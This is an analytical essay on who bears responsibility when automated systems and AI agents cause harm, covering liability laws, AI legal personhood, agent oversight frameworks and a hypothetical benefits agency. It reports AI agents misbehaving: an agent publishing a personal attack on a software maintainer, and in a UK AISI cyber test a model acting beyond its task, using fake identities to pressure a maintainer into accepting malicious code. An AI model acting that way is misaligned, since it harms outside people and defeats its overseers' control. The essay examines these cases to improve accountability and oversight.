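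Colorado passed a law in 2026 that divides liability between developers and deployers. According to Nguyen and colleagues, it applies to discrimination claims over important decisions that certain automated systems materially influenced, and it divides fault according to each company's relative share. A court could use a similar rule to settle the dispute between the agency and its vendor, though it would still have to work out the percentages.

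The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility before a crash happens. The government will authorise a self-driving vehicle only if a company takes responsibility for how the vehicle behaves. While the self-driving feature is on, the person in the driver's seat generally cannot be prosecuted for the way the vehicle drives, but remains responsible for things such as insurance and children's seat belts. The company can be fined or lose its authorisation, and withholding important safety information from the regulator is a crime. Under a 2018 law, the insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

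This seems the best answer to the moral crumple zone so far, because it protects the operator and names in advance who is responsible instead. But a vehicle qualifies only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone watching it. This approach would therefore not have protected Vasquez or McGee, who both had a duty to watch, and it does not protect users of driver-assistance systems.

The protection also ends if the car prompts the user to take over and they don't do so in the time allowed. If that time is too short, users could, like Beckers's distracted drivers, have a duty to act but little ability to do so. The government said in 2025 that it aimed to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

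A similar law for benefits would make the agency responsible for every automated suspension. It could also protect caseworkers from discipline for missing a mistake unless they had enough time to check the file.

### Should the AI system be a legal person?

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would be responsible for repairing any damage they caused. The idea has a precedent in companies, which are not human but can own property and pay damages. It would also give victims a single obvious defendant, so they would not have to trace a mistake through a chain of suppliers. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the proposal in 2018, and by 2020 the Parliament itself opposed legal personality for AI.

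The main practical problem with holding a machine liable is that it has no money of its own. If the tribunal had accepted Air Canada's argument, Moffatt would have had a claim for $650.88 against a chatbot that could not pay. A law could require owners to give each system a fund or an insurance policy, but then the owner would be paying. The law could instead require the owner to buy insurance, as Britain does for self-driving cars, without making the system a legal person.

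A machine with a small fund could also shield its owner from liability. A vendor might give its software €10,000 and tell claimants they can seek compensation only from that money. Companies already use subsidiaries in this way, but a subsidiary has directors whom a court can question and disqualify.

Under proportionate liability, victims could lose money even if nobody intended it. If a court put 15 per cent of the fault on the software and the software could not pay, the claimant would receive only €255 of her €300. It is better for her that the software cannot be a defendant, as long as its share of the fault goes to the agency or the vendor and not to her.

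Legal personality for an AI system would also do little to prevent harm. A fine changes a company's behaviour because people inside it lose money or their jobs. Fining the software would affect the vendor's staff only if the vendor bore the cost, and in that case a court could fine the vendor directly.

### What compensation leaves open

The culpability gap is the only one of the four responsibility gaps that strict liability leaves open by design, since a manufacturer can owe damages even when nobody was to blame.

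Compensation does not necessarily close either accountability gap. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family in less than two weeks, but the NTSB did not publish its full explanation of her death until November 2019. American law prohibits using an NTSB report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over the accident. A trial can force a company to explain itself in public, as Tesla had to in Miami, whereas a private settlement usually lets it stay silent. The EU's new rules on disclosing evidence will help people who sue, but they do not require companies to explain anything to those who don't. The OECD's recommended voluntary remedies include an apology and steps to prevent a repetition, which a court awarding damages may not order.

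Of the responsibility gaps, compensation is most likely to narrow the active one, because the threat of paying gives organisations a reason to take care. The more people claim, the stronger that reason is. If each of the agency's 32 missing caseworkers costs €200 a day, hiring them all would cost €6,400 a day. If all 100 people who wrongly lose their benefits each day recovered €300 each in late fees, the agency would owe €30,000 a day, much more than the caseworkers would cost.

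But if only ten of the 100 claimed, the agency would owe €3,000 and save money by changing nothing. Hiring the extra staff pays for itself only if at least 22 people a day claim successfully. Few people who are behind on their rent can afford to sue for €300, even if they know software flagged them.

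## Accountability for AI agents

The benefits agency's software only flags files. Suppose the agency replaces it with an AI agent, and staff give the agent the goal of stopping overpayments but let it choose the steps. For each claim, the agent reads the file, asks employers for records, texts the claimant, works out what she should receive and changes the payment.

The OECD examined the terms for such systems in *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (February 2026). According to the OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, AI agents perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy, use tools as needed to achieve specific goals, and adapt to changing circumstances. Agentic AI generally means several coordinated agents that divide up a complex objective and pursue it over a long period with minimal human supervision. Other organisations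 use the terms differently. In its article *Agentic AI* (2026), CNIL, the French data protection authority, counts about ten proposed definitions in the OECD's paper and says that none is universally accepted.

Under the OECD's definitions, the agency has an AI agent if one system finds suspicious claims, contacts employers and changes payments, and agentic AI if a separate agent does each task. The difference matters for responsibility because a mistake can pass from one agent to the next without anybody noticing. Both are AI systems as the OECD defines them, so principle 1.5 already applies to the people who build and run them.

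### More steps than anyone can review

If the agent takes 30 actions on each of 1,000 claims a day, the agency's ten caseworkers have 9.6 seconds to review each action.

Mistakes also accumulate. Suppose an agent takes 30 actions on each claim, each action is right 99.5 per cent of the time, and mistakes are independent of one another. The agent would then get all 30 actions right in about 86 per cent of claims (0.995³⁰). The other 14 per cent would contain at least one mistake, although the agent would look excellent in a test of any single step.

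Some of these mistakes will be harmless, but others will spread. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's digital regulator, gives the example of an agent that invents a stock figure, causing later steps to order far too many or too few goods. At the agency, the agent might misread the date a claimant changed jobs. Every later calculation could still be correct, so a caseworker who checked only the final sum would find nothing wrong.

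Agents also involve more companies. IMDA's list includes the model developer, the platform provider, the toolmakers, the company that assembles the finished system, the deployer and the users. Agents with different owners can produce a bad result together even if each does what its owner wanted. In another of IMDA's examples, a customer service agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a second agent blocks large refunds to protect revenue. The first could promise a customer a refund that the second then blocks, and neither owner would find a fault in their own system.

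Agents can also cause harm that nobody asked for. Anthropic (2026) describes a case in which a maintainer of matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, rejected a code contribution from an autonomous agent. The agent, which was running on the open-source platform OpenClaw, then published a personal attack on the maintainer to make him change his mind.

Matthias's argument would imply that nobody is responsible for this attack if whoever started the agent neither ordered nor foresaw it. But somebody chose to let an agent publish without a check, on a platform that, according to IMDA, had limited security controls. That person could have foreseen that the agent might harm someone, even if they could not have guessed whom. If they were sued in California, AB 316 would stop them from arguing in their defence that the agent had acted autonomously.

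### Vague goals and dishonesty

Sometimes a person would welcome a harmful step but prefers not to ask for it. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nils Köbis and co-authors, Nature, 2025) reports 13 studies of this with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, participants saw the result of a die roll and earned more for reporting a higher number. When they reported it themselves, about 95 per cent were honest.

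Other participants had a machine report for them. Some of them could only set the machine's goal, on a scale from accuracy to profit, which let them make it cheat without telling it to lie. Only 12 to 16 per cent of these participants remained honest.

Köbis and co-authors also had participants write instructions for human agents and for language models. The models were far more likely than the people to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Prohibitions that named the specific kind of cheating reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

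The stakes in these experiments were small, and companies have since released much stronger models. The finding about goals is still relevant because it concerns people as much as machines. If the agency's director told the agent to save €1 million a month, she would not have to tell it to cut off people entitled to their benefits, and she could later say truthfully that nobody had instructed it to do so. Someone should therefore have to justify the choice of goal, and the agency should record who set the target and how they expected the agent to meet it.

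### What organisations report

Many companies are already dealing with these problems. *Agentic AI in Organisations* draws on OECD interviews with practitioners about how they develop and use agents. It examines the governance challenges of agents' autonomy, human oversight, fitting agents into an organisation's existing work, and interactions between agents.

The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* found that 26 of the 31 organisations reporting under the second version of the voluntary Hiroshima framework build or deploy agents. Twenty of the 26 report specific practices for identifying agents' risks, and 16 describe how they address agents when managing risks over a system's lifecycle.

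Only eight of the 26 describe assessing the whole system, meaning the model together with its tools, data and memory, the other systems it connects to and the work it supports. The wider assessment matters because a model that is harmless when it can only read files may be dangerous when it can stop payments. Such an assessment doesn't require a large staff, since one of the eight is a micro-enterprise that checks what each tool "could do without human action".

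The other 18 may do more than they reported, but organisations that did not volunteer a report are probably less likely to assess whole systems.

Governments have started to discuss their own use of agents with each other. In September 2026, the OECD's *Governing with agentic AI* introduced a working group of officials from different countries. The officials believe that agents could improve public services, but that their capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them. They describe a person's role as setting an agent's goal and boundaries rather than directing each step. The group could help fill the gap that the OECD's due diligence guidance leaves for government bodies.

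### Singapore's framework

IMDA published the current version of its framework in May 2026, after more than 60 companies commented on the first. The framework asks organisations to limit risks before they deploy an agent, make people "meaningfully accountable", use technical controls, and help users act responsibly. Organisations that deploy agents remain accountable for what the agents do, as do the people who oversee them.

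IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space (what it can do) from its autonomy (its freedom to decide how to pursue a goal). An agent that may only read files has a small action-space, even if it can freely choose which ones to read. If an agent follows a fixed procedure, it has little autonomy, but it can still do great damage if the procedure ends with a payment. The agency's agent has both a large action-space and a lot of autonomy.

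How much freedom an agent should have depends partly on how serious a mistake would be and whether anyone could reverse it. The software company Dayos, one of IMDA's case studies, sorted its internal IT requests by these criteria. Its agent handles about 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, by itself, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, the agent finds the probable cause and proposes a solution, which an engineer must approve. The agent does not handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes.

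Dayos can correct a wrong password reset without lasting damage. The agency could restore a claimant's payments too, but by then she might have fallen behind on her rent. Whether an action is reversible should therefore depend on its effects on the person as well as on whether someone can change the database back.

### Limits on what an agent can do

IMDA recommends giving an agent only the tools and data it needs. It also prefers technical limits to written instructions. An agent may ignore or misinterpret an instruction not to stop payments, but it can't stop them if the payment system rejects its commands. Users also should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. A caseworker who is not allowed to see medical records could not use an agent to read them.

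A limit can also apply to a single task. At Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data company, an agent runs the monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital authorisation that sets which employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer. Special hardware blocks anything outside those terms. If the agent transferred too much while staying within the limit, the company would know who had set that limit.

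Limits also help because nobody has to predict exactly what will go wrong. The OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* discusses a guide for policymakers that recommends reducing vulnerabilities and stopping harm from spreading when its probability is hard to estimate. The agency may not know how often its agent will misread a date, but if the agent can stop at most 240 payments a day, it cannot wrongly stop 1,000 in a day.

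But an agent can do harm within its limits. Terminal 3's ceiling would not prevent an agent from overpaying one employee and underpaying another.

### Approving the actions that matter

If a person approves an agent's important actions, nobody needs to approve every step. IMDA suggests requiring approval for high-stakes and irreversible actions and for unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database unrelated to its task. Users may also set their own thresholds, such as a price above which purchases need approval. If no one is available to approve an action, the agent should not go ahead.

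At the agency, the obvious action to approve is stopping a payment. If the agent proposed 1,000 suspensions a day, the caseworkers would again have 4.8 minutes for each. The agent could help them use that time better than the old software did, because it could already have contacted the employer and the claimant. If this cut a proper check from 20 minutes to five, the ten caseworkers could do 960 checks a day.

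That depends on what the caseworker sees. IMDA advises organisations to keep approval requests short and clear, and to state the risk. This is sensible, since few people will read a long log. But if the agent writes the summary, the caseworker may be checking the agent's work against the agent's own account of it. IMDA also warns that a model's written reasoning may not accurately explain what it did. The request should therefore include the payslip and the claimant's reply, not just a summary of them.

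Evidence from programmers suggests that people stop approving individual steps as they get used to an agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of its coding agent Claude Code, found that new users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

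These users seem to have moved from being in the loop to being on the loop. That may be a good use of their attention, but the figures don't measure whether they interrupted at the right moments. Programmers also have an advantage over caseworkers, because they can often test the code and undo changes that don't work.

Tencent, the Chinese technology company, tries to limit how often its coding agent asks users for permission while keeping them in control. The agent can read files freely but must ask before it edits them or runs a command. It explains complicated commands in plain language and asks again if a command resembles one the user has allowed before but looks riskier. Users can loosen the settings for less important projects.

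IMDA recommends checking whether human approval still works by tracking how often people reject an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. It treats a low rejection rate as a possible sign of automation bias. But the rate is as ambiguous for agents as it is for the benefits flags, so hidden cases with known answers would be a better test.

### Identity, logs and a named owner

If something goes wrong, investigators need to know which agent acted and on whose behalf. IMDA recommends giving each agent its own verifiable identity and keeping a central register of agents and their permissions. The record should show whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular user. This is still difficult because most identity systems assume a single person with fixed permissions, while an agent may work for several people or create other agents to help it.

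IMDA would allow an organisation to link an agent's identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent. Linking it to a supervising agent is risky unless that agent can be traced to a person. Otherwise the agency could trace a wrongful suspension from one agent to another and never reach anyone who could explain it to the claimant. Linking it to a department is better, but only if someone there meets the tracing condition.

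Claimants may soon have their own agents. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) advises public services to check who runs an incoming agent and what its user has allowed it to do, then give the user a receipt and a way to undo the result. Services won't be able to recognise some agents because they work through the user's ordinary browser, so the paper also recommends limits on the actions themselves. For example, if a claimant's agent tried to withdraw her appeal, the agency could ask her to confirm it.

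A log can reveal a problem only if someone looks at it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which the company's models got into other organisations' real systems during tests built by an outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to it.

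Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It did not find the fourth, from January 2026, until August, because the first search had missed some relevant records. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and used its own model, Claude, to review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. A person who spent one minute on each of these would need more than 70 years of full-time work. Anthropic found nothing else as serious in the wider search.

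Anthropic could hardly have done this without AI, but it meant people were relying on one AI system to find out what other AI systems had done. A company in this position should at least have people read a random sample of the transcripts that the reviewing model labeled harmless.

Someone must also be responsible for acting on what the logs show. For an agent that drafts internal reports, the professional services firm PwC Singapore assigns separate duties to the people who assess its risks, build it and approve its drafts. A "use case owner" remains accountable for the agent's responsible use and for making sure that people oversee it. The agency needs an owner like this, with the authority to reduce the number of suspensions or switch the agent off. An owner who could only sign the form would be the scapegoat that critics of the tracing condition fear.

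### The UK AI Security Institute's test

A test in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to divide responsibility, even when the organisations involved are knowledgeable and fairly open. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was measuring how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks by asking them to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. It tested seven models in 122 runs, and in ten of those runs an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the test (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026).

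AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 carried out 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

No one had told the model to deceive anybody, but AISI had made several choices that allowed it to happen. It deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to learn what a capable attacker could do with the models. It had no monitoring designed to watch the agents while they worked. The actions began on 25 July, and AISI noticed them on 28 July, when its general security system detected unusual data transfers. It stopped all the runs within an hour.

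In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, AISI had causal power because it could stop the agents quickly, but it lacked epistemic access for up to three days. It admits that it had accepted the risk of giving earlier models internet access and was too slow to reconsider as models improved. The test had a good aim and its set-up was common practice, but neither justified leaving the agents unwatched. AISI probably bears the largest share of the responsibility, because it ran the test and was in the best position to prevent the incident.

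The model's instructions also contributed. In some runs, a mistake in the task description led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed without going beyond the intended task. AISI had not told the agents to avoid using the internet against other people or manipulating them, because it did not think models trained by their developers to behave well needed such instructions.

Better instructions might not have been enough, because in some runs the agents went beyond the task even though they had everything they needed to solve it properly. AISI later replayed the situation in simulations and reported that telling Mythos 5 its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often (AISI, 2026). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that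 its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

This is a clear failure of the tracking condition. The most important fact was that the target was a real person, but that fact did not change the model's behaviour, even though the model could output the relevant moral reason.

Anthropic is responsible for that part of the problem because it trained the model. It can fairly point out that AISI ran the test without safeguards that Anthropic uses in its generally released models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) emphasises these conditions but also calls the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". These safeguards are a second layer of protection, and their absence does not explain why the model tried to deceive people.

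Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models, although the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5. Anthropic might therefore argue that preventing such behaviour was beyond the state of the art, which would limit its duties under the OECD's principle 1.5. But if no developer can reliably prevent it, every developer has a stronger duty to warn the people who use its models. Developers also learn about such faults through testing, so it would be bad if fear of blame made them less willing to let outsiders test their models.

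The maintainer, rather than AISI or Anthropic, kept the malicious code out of the project, despite never having agreed to act as a safeguard for a government test. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on people's vigilance rather than on a technical barrier. If the maintainer had accepted the code, the software's users might well have put them in a moral crumple zone by blaming them first.

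After the incident, AISI published its mistakes, contacted the people affected and planned an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It also decided to monitor tests as they run and to require a justification for internet access. These steps come close to accountability in Bovens's sense, though the main consequence for AISI so far has been embarrassment. AISI's report, published in August 2026, will also make it hard for anyone who gives a powerful agent open internet access without monitoring it to argue that deception was unforeseeable.

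### The British call for human control

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" and could soon improve itself without human direction (Self, *Burnham*, 2026). *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says Britain will seek an agreement through the G20 in 2027 that covers human oversight, the disclosure of incidents and independent checks.

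People cannot control agents by approving everything they do. IMDA considers continuous oversight of every agent's work "impractical at scale". At the benefits agency, approving 30,000 actions a day at one minute each would take 63 caseworkers, while properly checking all 1,000 of the old software's flags takes only 42. If caseworkers had to approve every action, the agency would be better off without the agent.

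This is a good argument against making people approve every step, but Burnham's principle does not have to require this. Officials at the pension office control its automatic decisions without approving each one. People could control an agent in a similar way by choosing its goal, limiting its powers, approving a few important actions and being able to stop it.

These methods may not work on more capable agents, which is the harder objection. AISI did not predict what Mythos 5 would do with an internet connection, whereas an official can predict what a pension system will do when the registry records a death. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports AISI's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

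If so, the word "always" in Burnham's principle would require governments to forgo some uses of agents. The principle implies that people should not use an agent for a task unless someone can show that the available limits and checks keep people in control of it, even if the agent would be faster and cheaper. Dayos already follows this rule for security changes, which it leaves to its engineers until it has better safeguards.
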